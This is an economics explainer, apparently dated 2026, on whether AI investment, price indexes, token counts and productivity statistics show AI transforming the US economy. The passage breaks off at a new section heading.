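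Electricity is the weakest case for now. Construction of power facilities, including oil and gas, rose 6 percent over the past year, and Furman thinks some of that is for data centers. If new plants keep up with new demand, data centers will take less power from other users, but building the plants takes workers and equipment.

### Spending stock market gains

Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, distinguishes two ways AI could be propping up the economy. One is investment, and the other is the stock market, because shareholders who feel richer spend more (the wealth effect).

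AI has made shareholders much richer. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. When Furman adds the stock market boom to the simulation, the effect on GDP doubles to 0.6 percent, and unemployment falls by 0.3 points instead of 0.1.

Other estimates of the wealth effect are larger. Econbrowser cites work by Bigot and Espic, who attribute about 1 point of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth of all kinds, including houses. That is about two-thirds of a point of GDP growth. If two-fifths of it came from AI stocks, AI's part would be a little under 0.3 points in a single year, about what Furman's model gives for more than two years. Baker's figures for 2026 also suggest a larger effect. Total wages rose by only 0.6 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, yet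 consumption grew at a 3.8 percent rate in that quarter and spending in restaurants at 8.8 percent. Baker thinks richer households are spending their stock gains, though some people are also saving less.

GDP minus AI investment, a common estimate of the economy without AI, still includes spending that the AI boom caused. For example, a dinner that a shareholder buys with gains on chip stocks counts as consumption, so it is not subtracted. Such spending is also not evidence of what AI can do, because the money comes from investors' expectations of future profits.

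### If AI turned out to be ordinary

The boom would look much the same so far if AI proved about as useful as earlier kinds of business software. Companies commit to data centers years before they know how much customers will pay, so the amount they spend reflects what they expect. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that this spending will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, more than in the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications. Spending on that scale is weak evidence that the expectations are right, since the profits that companies expected from the telecommunications boom never came.

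The difference should eventually appear in what data centers earn. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies rent out these racks for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a fully used rack pays for itself in under a year. From this they infer that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the data center investment.

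That inference holds only if most of the services go to final buyers, which is doubtful because Bontadini and colleagues' figures imply that households and governments spent less than $19 billion on AI applications in 2025. Computing for training models does count as investment, but AI companies pay for some of it with investors' money. If AI were ordinary, that money would run out and rents would fall. If rents fell to a quarter of the lowest current price, the same rack would take about three years to pay for itself, and by then better chips might have made it hard to rent at all.

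Furman calculates that if the data center boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is far from a recession. His estimate relies on the FRB/US model, which treats rises and falls alike. Econbrowser estimates a larger loss from the stock market alone, about two-thirds of a point of GDP growth if household wealth merely stopped rising.

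Debt could make the fall worse than either figure. The capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. For the first time, that is more than their operations bring in, and they are filling the gap with leases, private loans and joint ventures. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) expects the borrowing to make AI investment much more sensitive to interest rates. Before this, AI investment kept growing while other business investment slipped below its recent peak. Furman lists the financial system among the things that FRB/US handles poorly, so the simulation's mild outcome is least reliable for a bust that spreads through lenders.

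With 75 percent of data center spending going abroad, a $100 cut in that investment would directly remove only about $25 of American production, and foreign chip and server factories would lose the rest. The United States would keep the data centers it had already built, but about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment that newer chips can quickly make obsolete. The other third is real estate and power infrastructure, which would stay useful for longer.

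## Does more AI spending mean more AI output?

Data centers pay off only if customers keep buying AI services. Customers are spending more, but spending is a price multiplied by a quantity, and AI prices have been falling. To find out how much more AI people are getting, divide one change by the other:

change in quantity = change in spending ÷ change in price

If spending triples in a year while prices fall by 24.5 percent, the quantity rises to about 4.0 times its earlier level (3 ÷ 0.755). If prices fall by 38.5 percent, it rises to about 4.9 times that level (3 ÷ 0.615). Bontadini and colleagues calculated both rates from the prices of the same AI models. The rates differ only because the 38.5 percent includes an estimate of how much the models improved.

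### What a price index for AI has to do

A deflator for AI has to compare the price of the same service at two dates, even though the service on sale at the later date is better. The simplest method, a matched-model index, follows the price of each model for as long as it is on sale. For example, a model might always cost $10 per million tokens. If its maker releases another a year later that can do twice as much for the same price, and every customer switches, they get twice as much for their money. The index still shows no change, because neither model's price moved. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in its consumer price index.

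Hedonic methods, which BEA adopted for computers in the 1980s, would capture the improvement if there were a stable way to measure it. Computers can be compared by speed and memory size, but AI models are scored on benchmarks, or standard tests, which go out of date as models reach the top marks or train on the questions. Bontadini and colleagues add that AI tends to improve in jumps, while hedonic methods work best when products improve steadily along a fixed list of features.

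Zhu built a hedonic index anyway, using 21,024 posted prices and a single capability number for each model, estimated from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks. The regression is

log of price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much price rises with capability, and the change in the month effect is the price change for a given capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 59 percent. Comparing matched models gave a decline of only 7 percent a year. The average posted price of models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, so the whole decline in the capability-adjusted price comes from the models' growing capability.

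Half of the index's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

### Dividing a price by a test score

Bontadini and colleagues used a simpler method. For 21 models released by five companies between March 2023 and March 2026, they averaged each model's posted prices for input and output tokens. The average was $45 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $21 for the last model in their trend. They then divided each model's average price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number.

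The trend lines show the token price falling by 24.5 percent a year and the capability-adjusted price by 38.5 percent, but both estimates have wide confidence intervals. The token price could have been falling by 46 percent a year or rising by 6 percent. The capability-adjusted price fell by between 14 and 56 percent a year, so a tripling of spending in a year could mean anything from 3.5 to 6.9 times as much AI.

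Bontadini and colleagues estimate the trend from 19 releases, leaving out one unusually cheap model and one unusually expensive one, and giving six premium models a quarter of the normal weight. GPT-4 steepens the line because it comes first and has the highest price of the 13 releases with full weight. Without it, the same regression on the other 18 gives a capability-adjusted fall of about 29 percent a year, with an interval from a 51 percent fall to a 4 percent rise. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its figures may change. Haskel (2026), one of its authors, puts the quality-adjusted fall at 30 percent in a summary, *Our AI work*.

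Dividing by the score is a bigger problem than the small sample. Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it warns that the absolute values are meaningless. Saying that 150 is 15 percent better than 130 is like saying that 23°C is 15 percent hotter than 20°C. In Fahrenheit, those temperatures are 73.4 and 68, a difference of 8 percent. Moving the zero of the capability scale changes the adjusted price in the same way.

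The draft's figures also imply three different scores for GPT-4. GPT-5's token price is 13.3 percent of GPT-4's and its adjusted price is 7.6 percent of GPT-4's, so if GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-4 must score 150 × 7.6 ÷ 13.3, or about 86. The same calculation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 96, and the growth rates that the draft reports for the index give about 118. The table shows how the choice of score affects the adjusted price of the $21 model, which would score about 160.

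| Scores used | GPT-4 | $21 model | Capability-adjusted price (GPT-4 = $45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the draft's price data for GPT-5 | 86 | 160 | $11 |
| GPT-4's score implied by the index's growth rates | 118 | 160 | $15 |
| The row above, minus 100 points each | 18 | 60 | $6 |

Bontadini and colleagues report a fall from $45 to about $8, which matches none of these rows. Three years of 38.5 percent declines would reduce $45 to about $10.50.

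Even on a scale with a natural zero, the value of a point would be unclear. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. If GPT-4 scores 118 and GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5 is 1.27 times as capable by the ratio of scores. But its 32-point lead corresponds to more than six doublings of the time horizon, which would let it complete tasks about 84 times as long. Neither ratio is right for a deflator unless buyers value the models in that proportion.

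Zhu's regression doesn't depend on where the capability scale puts its zero, because adding 100 points to every model's score changes only the constant. But the estimated price decline still depends on the size of the gaps between models, not just their ranking. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and found signs in six of them that some models may have trained on the questions. Dropping the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price decline slowed from 40 percent a year to 29 percent, or from 59 to 32 percent when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value.

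### The cheapest model that will do

Many researchers avoid the scale by picking a level of benchmark performance and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *Measuring the AI Economy* starts with token prices falling about 97 percent a year at constant performance. It reduces this to 94 percent because models' answers to benchmark questions were getting about 2.2 times longer each year.

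These declines are much steeper than the others partly because the method assumes that buyers choose the cheapest model of a given quality, and few do. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90 percent less there than proprietary models with similar benchmark scores, yet they have consistently handled less than 30 percent of the tokens. The price of matching the best performance of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. An index of the cheapest model measures what customers could have saved by accepting the old quality.

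The choice of index therefore matters a lot. The last column shows how much the quantity of AI would grow in a year if spending tripled.

| Price index | Period | Price change per year | Quantity if spending triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | −7% | 3.2 times |
| Bontadini and colleagues, token price | Mar 2023–Mar 2026 | −24.5% | 4.0 times |
| Bontadini and colleagues, capability-adjusted | Mar 2023–Mar 2026 | −38.5% | 4.9 times |
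| Zhu, hedonic | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | −40% | 5.0 times |
| OECD, text models | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | about −51% | about 6 times |
| *Measuring the AI Economy*, cheapest model | 2023–2025 | −94% | about 50 times |

The OECD row comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026), which reports that prices fell nearly 80 percent over the whole period. The indexes cover different periods and represent different buyers. They also depend on the mix of models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, so an index that gives cheap models more weight falls faster. Most of these indexes use posted prices, while many large customers negotiate private discounts. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve decided not to publish a token price series,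 partly for this reason.

### Does cheaper AI raise spending?

When a price falls, people buy more, and whether they also spend more depends on the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1.5 means that a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 1.5 percent. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, then

change in spending = (change in price)^(1 − elasticity)

with both changes written as multiples. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, use rises 2.8 times and spending rises by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises by 41 percent and spending falls by 29 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, use doubles and spending stays the same. AI companies' revenue could therefore shrink while people use more and more AI.

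When a falling price increases total spending, commentators often call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Fortune's *Tokens are getting cheaper* (2026) discusses companies' rising AI bills in these terms. The evidence for the paradox is weak. Several providers often sell the same model on OpenRouter at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day changes in those prices to estimate short-run elasticities just above 1, the level at which a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. whoisnnamdi's blog post *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, which also uses OpenRouter data, finds an elasticity of almost exactly 1, with price explaining only 18 percent of the variation in a model's token volume.

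With an elasticity of 1.1, a 38.5 percent price cut raises spending by only about 5 percent. If spending triples, nearly all of the increase must come from something else, such as models that can do new kinds of work, new customers, or software that calls the models more often. Such growth is stronger evidence for transformative AI than growth that depends on price cuts, although it could also come from companies buying AI because their competitors do.

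The elasticity for the whole market may be below 1, because some of the measured response is customers switching providers, which adds nothing to total use. Over several years it could be higher, because firms need time to build products around cheap AI. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens, according to *AI Premium*, a study of OpenRouter's data, and developers who use a marketplace to compare prices are probably more price-sensitive than most customers.

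### Why five times the tokens isn't five times the value

Counting tokens may avoid the trouble with prices, but tokens are not a uniform unit. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) suggests that they could become the standard measure of AI use. A kilowatt-hour delivers the same energy whoever sells it, whereas a million tokens from a small model and a million from the best one are different products. An agent may also send its notes back to the model at every step. If it has 50,000 tokens of notes and takes 20 steps, it uses a million tokens just rereading them. Providers charge much less for these tokens, but in a simple count they weigh the same as any others.

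The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens AI used per task rose about 100,000-fold over seven years, while the longest software tasks that AI could usually manage went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. If that means from three seconds to three hours, the work per task grew 3,600-fold, and tokens per hour of human work grew almost thirtyfold. Most of the extra tokens went into doing longer tasks, but a forecaster who used tokens to measure work would still have overstated its growth by a factor of almost thirty.

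The same adjustment matters over a single year. If a firm's token use rises fivefold and each task takes 2.2 times as many tokens, the increase seen in answers to benchmark questions, the firm completes about 2.3 times as many tasks. Each task may take more tokens because the tasks are harder, or just because the model writes more.

Even if AI did five times as many tasks, it would not produce five times the value, because people use an expensive tool first where it helps most. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks for which AI is worth $20 each and another 400 for which it is worth $4 each. When AI costs $10 a task, the firm uses it for the first 100, spending $1,000 and getting $2,000 of value. When the price falls to $2, the firm still spends $1,000 but uses AI for all 500 tasks. Its use of AI has grown fivefold, while the value has grown 1.8-fold, to $3,600.

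This gap can be large in practice. Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026) describes executives who encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible, called "tokenmaxxing", and then cut back after spending millions of dollars. During the first phase, token counts partly reflected the instruction to use AI. Tokens are also getting easier to produce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

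*Measuring the AI Economy* finds enormous growth in AI output and estimates how much of it could reach GDP. If all the improvement in quality had passed through to final products, real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, because better benchmark scores may not help customers much and many people use powerful models for simple jobs.

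Pricing by result would bring the statistics closer to what customers value. Bontadini and colleagues note, for example, that Salesforce charges a fixed rate for each conversation its AI agents complete. A statistician would still have to judge whether this year's conversations are harder than last year's.

No one has yet shown what has happened to the typical price of a completed task. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests, but couldn't tell whether the result was rising or falling, mainly because the token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu also cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold each year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind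 that estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

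## What can productivity statistics show?

Productivity statistics come closer than token counts to showing whether people who use AI get more done, because they compare the economy's output with the hours worked to produce it. They are also harder to inflate than AI spending, which rises when a company moves a budget to AI or relabels a product as AI. Neither change affects output or hours, so output per hour stays the same.

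That makes output per hour a better test than revenue or investment, and some economists now see its growth as the first sign that AI is changing the American economy. But output per hour can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What else raises output per hour

One reason is the business cycle. Firms don't hire and fire in step with their sales, so when orders recover after a slump, a half-idle factory can fill them with the staff it already has. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. That was the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic shutdowns.

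Measured productivity can also change when the mix of people with jobs changes. Suppose half of a country's 100 workers produce $40 an hour and the other half produce $80, so the average is $60. If ten of the $40 workers lose their jobs, the average rises to $62.22, or 3.7 percent, although no one has become more productive. AI could have this effect if it led firms to hire fewer beginners, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence of slower hiring of young workers. But in BEA's industry data, Highfill and Samuels found that AI was associated with a shift toward younger and less educated workers, so the direction of the effect isn't clear. Growth accountants adjust TFP for workers' education and experience, but the headline figure for output per hour isn't adjusted this way.

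Capital deepening also raises output per hour. TFP is supposed to exclude this effect, but it can do so only if statisticians measure the capital. BLS has no separate measure of AI. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, explain that BLS captures AI implicitly, through the software firms use in production. They suggest that the rapid growth of software investment from 2021 to 2024 may be one sign of AI use. But their clearest example, the publishing industry (which includes software publishers), more than doubled its investment in two kinds of software in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year.

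Finally, BLS revises its productivity estimates. In November 2026, it estimated that output per hour had grown at a 3.6 percent rate in the third quarter. A month later it raised the figure to 4.9 percent, almost entirely because BEA had raised its estimate of output. The estimate of growth over the whole year rose from the 2.1 percent reported in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent. A forecaster who expects AI to add a few tenths of a point a year is looking for an effect no larger than this 0.3-point revision.

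### The productivity J-curve

All of these problems can make productivity look better than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes one that first makes it look worse. To get much out of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and is useful in most industries, firms have to redesign their work, retrain their staff and develop new products. The results last for years, so they are a kind of intangible capital, but national accounts mostly treat the cost as an everyday expense.

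Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year they go back to making goods, and the new way of working raises the firm's output by 5 percent.

| Year | Measured output | Unrecorded investment | True output | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
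| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $10.5 million | $0 | $10.5 million | $105,000 |

True output per employee stays level for two years and then rises by 5 percent. Measured output per employee falls by 10 percent and then jumps by almost 17 percent, which looks like a J on a chart. The extra $0.5 million a year is the return on a $2 million asset that the statisticians never recorded, so they will attribute it to TFP even though it comes from capital deepening.

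For a whole economy, the size of the error in any year is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (v − 1) × (investment ÷ output) × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here v is the total value of the recorded and hidden assets that come with each dollar of recorded investment. Suppose AI investment is 2 percent of output and each recorded dollar comes with $2 of hidden assets, so v is 3. When AI investment grows by 30 percent a year and the capital stock by 10 percent, measured TFP growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the stock grows by 15 percent, measured TFP growth is 0.4 points too high. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same rate, even though the hidden investment continues.

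Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate v. If investors pay more for a company than its recorded assets are worth, the difference may be the value of its hidden assets. In data on public American companies, each extra dollar of research and development capital was associated with roughly $2 to $3 of market value. They calculate that, with hidden assets included, American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Because the gap was still widening, official figures were understating TFP growth by about 0.3 points a year. So after decades of business computing, the economy as a whole had not reached the stage where official figures overstate TFP growth.

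The method depends on share prices being right. Investors also pay for monopoly profits and for hoped-for gains that may never arrive, and the calculation would count both as hidden capital. During an AI stock boom, it could show a large hidden investment in AI that firms never made.

### Can any flat line be the start of a J?

Like the argument from delay about electricity, the J-curve is hard to refute, because the figures for the first two years in the example would be exactly the same if the redesign had failed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made this point in a note quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that perhaps AI has a J-curve, or "Maybe not".

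But the theory can explain a slowdown only if there was enough hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this for 2017. American growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points between two recent periods, which came to about $107 billion of missing output that year. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26 billion to $39 billion, so explaining the gap would have required $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. They thought that plausible for 2017, but unlikely for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller.

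The same arithmetic limits how much growth a J-curve can hide today. Unrecorded investment has to rise by about 1 percent of GDP every year to keep one percentage point of annual growth out of the statistics. After five years it would be 5 percent of GDP, or about $1.7 trillion in the United States. Firms would be paying people to do that work, so it ought to show up in training budgets, consultants' bills and surveys of how employees spend their time. Hiding a single year of 20 percent growth would take unrecorded investment worth a fifth of GDP. A J-curve can therefore explain why a modest benefit from AI isn't visible yet, but it can't hide the growth rates in the strictest definitions of transformative AI.

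A dated prediction is another way to test the theory. Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet $400 on how much American productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). BLS reports growth of 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. So far that favors Brynjolfsson, the optimist. But the bet's outcome won't show why productivity grew, and several of the years it covers came before most firms had used generative AI.

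### The American pickup of 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, BLS cut its estimate of the jobs that American employers had added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's argument in the *Financial Times* that the revision pointed to higher productivity. Output had stayed strong, growing 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, while employers had used much less labor than previously estimated. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7 percent, almost double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent, and interpreted this as the start of the J-curve's harvest phase.

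Neither piece of news supports quite that much. The 403,000 missing jobs are about a quarter of 1 percent of total employment, so they explain only about a quarter of a point of the 1.3-point gap in productivity growth. BEA's early estimates put fourth-quarter growth at 0.5 percent, not 3.7. That difference lowers Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent by about 0.8 points if the figure measures growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but by only about 0.2 points if it compares yearly averages.

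Marketplace reported that productivity had also grown by 2.7 percent in 2024, so 2025 continued a pickup that had already begun. The latest official figures look strong compared with the 2010s, but ordinary for the period since the Second World War.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to Q3 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to Q3 2026 | 2.3 |
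| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 2.4 |
| Q3 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9 |

*American businesses outside farming (BLS).*

Skeptics accept that productivity has picked up but dispute the cause. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm and argues that the growth could come from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI. But once imports are subtracted, AI investment added little to growth in 2025 and almost nothing in the third quarter of 2026, so building infrastructure can't explain much of the pickup.

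The argument about labor is stronger. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck finds that the slowdown in labor input growth is large enough to explain the whole rise in TFP growth, leaving a slightly negative contribution from technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's version of TFP, which tries to remove the effect of firms working their existing staff and machines harder, gives a similar result. If firms are only temporarily getting by with fewer people, the gain will disappear when they start hiring again.

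Labor growth would also slow if AI were doing part of the work, so slower labor growth can't settle the question on its own. Luck also cites slower growth in capital, which is odd if firms are investing heavily in technology that makes their workers more productive. Luck acknowledges that badly mismeasured intangible capital could explain this, and the J-curve predicts such mismeasurement. The San Francisco figures are more useful here because they bear directly on whether people are working harder or better.

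Comparing industries avoids some of these problems, since a business cycle affects many industries at once. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries by how much of their work AI could do. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but it was also growing faster there before generative AI. If AI were driving the pickup, the gap should have widened, but so far it hasn't widened much. Carollo and colleagues, also at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes. They point out that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

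Two other findings from 2026 are consistent with this. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of about 30 percent in two uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Highfill and Samuels found that AI raised productivity and saved inputs, but the result weakened when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. Even Chad Syverson, one of the three economists behind the J-curve, says the national data can't yet show whether AI has had an effect or how large it is, though he accepts that it has raised productivity in particular businesses (Syverson 2026).

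### Half of the growth came from software

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) claim in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI is already visible in official figures. American output per hour grew by 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. They attribute half of the growth after 2017, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration, to software.

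This method adds two contributions, TFP growth in making software and capital deepening from using it, much as economists did for computers in the 1990s. Software and the research behind it make up only about 6 percent of American business outside farming, but they account for more than 40 percent of the rise in TFP growth from 0.4 to 0.9 percent a year.

The team starts its later period in 2017 because Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But most of the software that firms bought in those seven years had little to do with transformers, so calling all of software's contribution "AI" is a form of relabeling. The result does show that software is now a big enough part of the economy that faster progress in making it can move national figures quickly. Steam engines took about a century to reach a comparable share of GDP. On that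 basis, the team estimates that AI could eventually add as much as 1 percentage point a year to American productivity growth, and about 0.3 points in Europe.

### AI rented through the cloud

Comparing industries, as Soto and colleagues do, only works if the statistics assign output to the right industry. Cloud computing makes that harder. Suppose a group of hospitals sells $150 million of care a year and buys $46 million of supplies, so its value added is $104 million. It then replaces software it owns with an equally good AI service that it rents for $4 million a year. The care it provides and the hours its staff work stay the same. But rent for a cloud service counts as an intermediate purchase, so the hospitals' purchases rise to $50 million, their value added falls to $100 million, and their measured output per hour drops by almost 4 percent.

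The $4 million now counts as the cloud provider's income, so the hospitals look less productive and the provider more productive. The information industry is in Soto and colleagues' most exposed group, while hospitals are in the middle one. Switching to the cloud could therefore widen the gap between the groups even if AI made no one more productive.

TFP is less sensitive to this because the hospitals' recorded output and the capital they appear to use both fall, and in this example the two changes roughly cancel. Bontadini and colleagues argue that while cloud spending is growing fast, the fall in recorded output is the larger of the two, so measured TFP is too low in industries adopting AI.

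The error matters for another signal too. Economists compare what AI capital earns with what workers earn to judge whether AI is replacing labor. If the price of AI falls and AI's income still rises relative to wages, firms must be replacing people with AI readily. In an industry that rents its AI, the ratio has to include the payments for cloud services:

AI capital income ÷ labor income = (recorded income from AI capital + payments for cloud AI) ÷ wages

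Suppose the hospitals pay $60 million in wages, earn $2 million from AI software they still own, and rent the $4 million service. Their recorded ratio is 2 ÷ 60, or 3.3 percent, but the correct ratio is 6 ÷ 60, or 10 percent. The recorded ratio for the provider's industry is too high because it includes the same $4 million.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, addresses part of the problem. It treats a firm as having invested in cloud hardware if the firm signs a long contract for exclusive use of the hardware and bears the risk of operating it. A software license of a year or more also counts as the customer's asset, even if the software runs in the cloud.

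That still leaves out AI bought by the token or through an ordinary subscription, which Bontadini and colleagues call the fastest-growing part of AI spending in the cloud. Statisticians can't easily fill the gap, because cloud companies spread each customer's work across many machines and places. According to official guidance from October 2025, most agencies can't trace where the computing happens and should follow the payments instead.

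Coding agents also make investment harder to measure. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 for tokens, and an agent uses them to write a program that the firm will run for five years. Under the existing rules, the program is an investment, and the tokens are part of its cost. But the firm's bill looks the same as one for tokens used to answer customers' emails, and unless statisticians can tell the two apart, GDP will leave out the program.

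### Faster tasks and finished work

Experiments regularly find that AI makes people 15 to 50 percent faster at particular tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of that speedup carries through to finished products. They followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to identify when each developer started using AI tools. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

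The three kinds of tools were programs that suggest code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of the work | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
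| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote more than 17 times as much code and released 30 percent more software. A forecaster who counted lines of code would have inferred a much larger change than one who counted releases.

The economists' explanation is that people still have to review the code, fix it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's work and this human effort is 0.25, which means that a lot more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. For two inputs that matter equally, that elasticity gives

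output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

with each input starting at 1. If code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If code becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26 percent. On this account, AI could raise output much further only by taking over the reviewing as well, or by writing code that needs less of it.

Even the 30 percent may overstate what reached users. On four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. More of them have almost no users. These apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

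Developers chose when to adopt AI, and those who did may have been about to get busier anyway. The study found no sign of this in their earlier activity, and it used the adoption of coding tools without AI as a further check. A larger limitation is that software that companies write for their own use never appears in an app store. If AI helps most there, flat app use is weak evidence of its effect. Generative AI has also advanced furthest in software, so other work may show smaller gains at every stage.

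Newer activity figures are even more striking but no more conclusive. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that its activity measures don't establish how much more usable software there is. Part of the rise could also be relabeling, because a commit is counted only if it names the tool.

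Surveys find a similar gap in other kinds of firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American companies and found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. The measured gains came mainly from new products and extra demand rather than lower costs, and any extra demand that came from competitors leaves the country no better off.

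Estimates of AI use depend on the question and on who answers. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau estimate, from a sample of mostly small firms, that 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey of mostly large corporations had put the figure at 88 percent a few months before. Half of workers had used AI on the job by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it every day.

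Economists can combine such numbers into a forecast. In one 2024 calculation, AI can help with about 30 percent of tasks, firms find it profitable in 20 percent of those, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 30 percent over ten years. The gain in productivity growth is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 10, or 0.18 percentage points a year, which is less than BLS's revision to the past year's productivity growth. Other projections range from 0.12 to 3.5 points. A boost of 3.5 points would be hard to miss within a year or two, even in data this noisy, but a boost of 0.12 points might never be distinguishable from ordinary fluctuations.

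## Could AI transform the economy while GDP barely moves?

A small productivity gain can be lost in the noise of economic statistics. Some economists and forecasters argue that even a very large change could leave GDP almost flat. If they are right, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that transformative AI is far away.

### Answers nobody pays for

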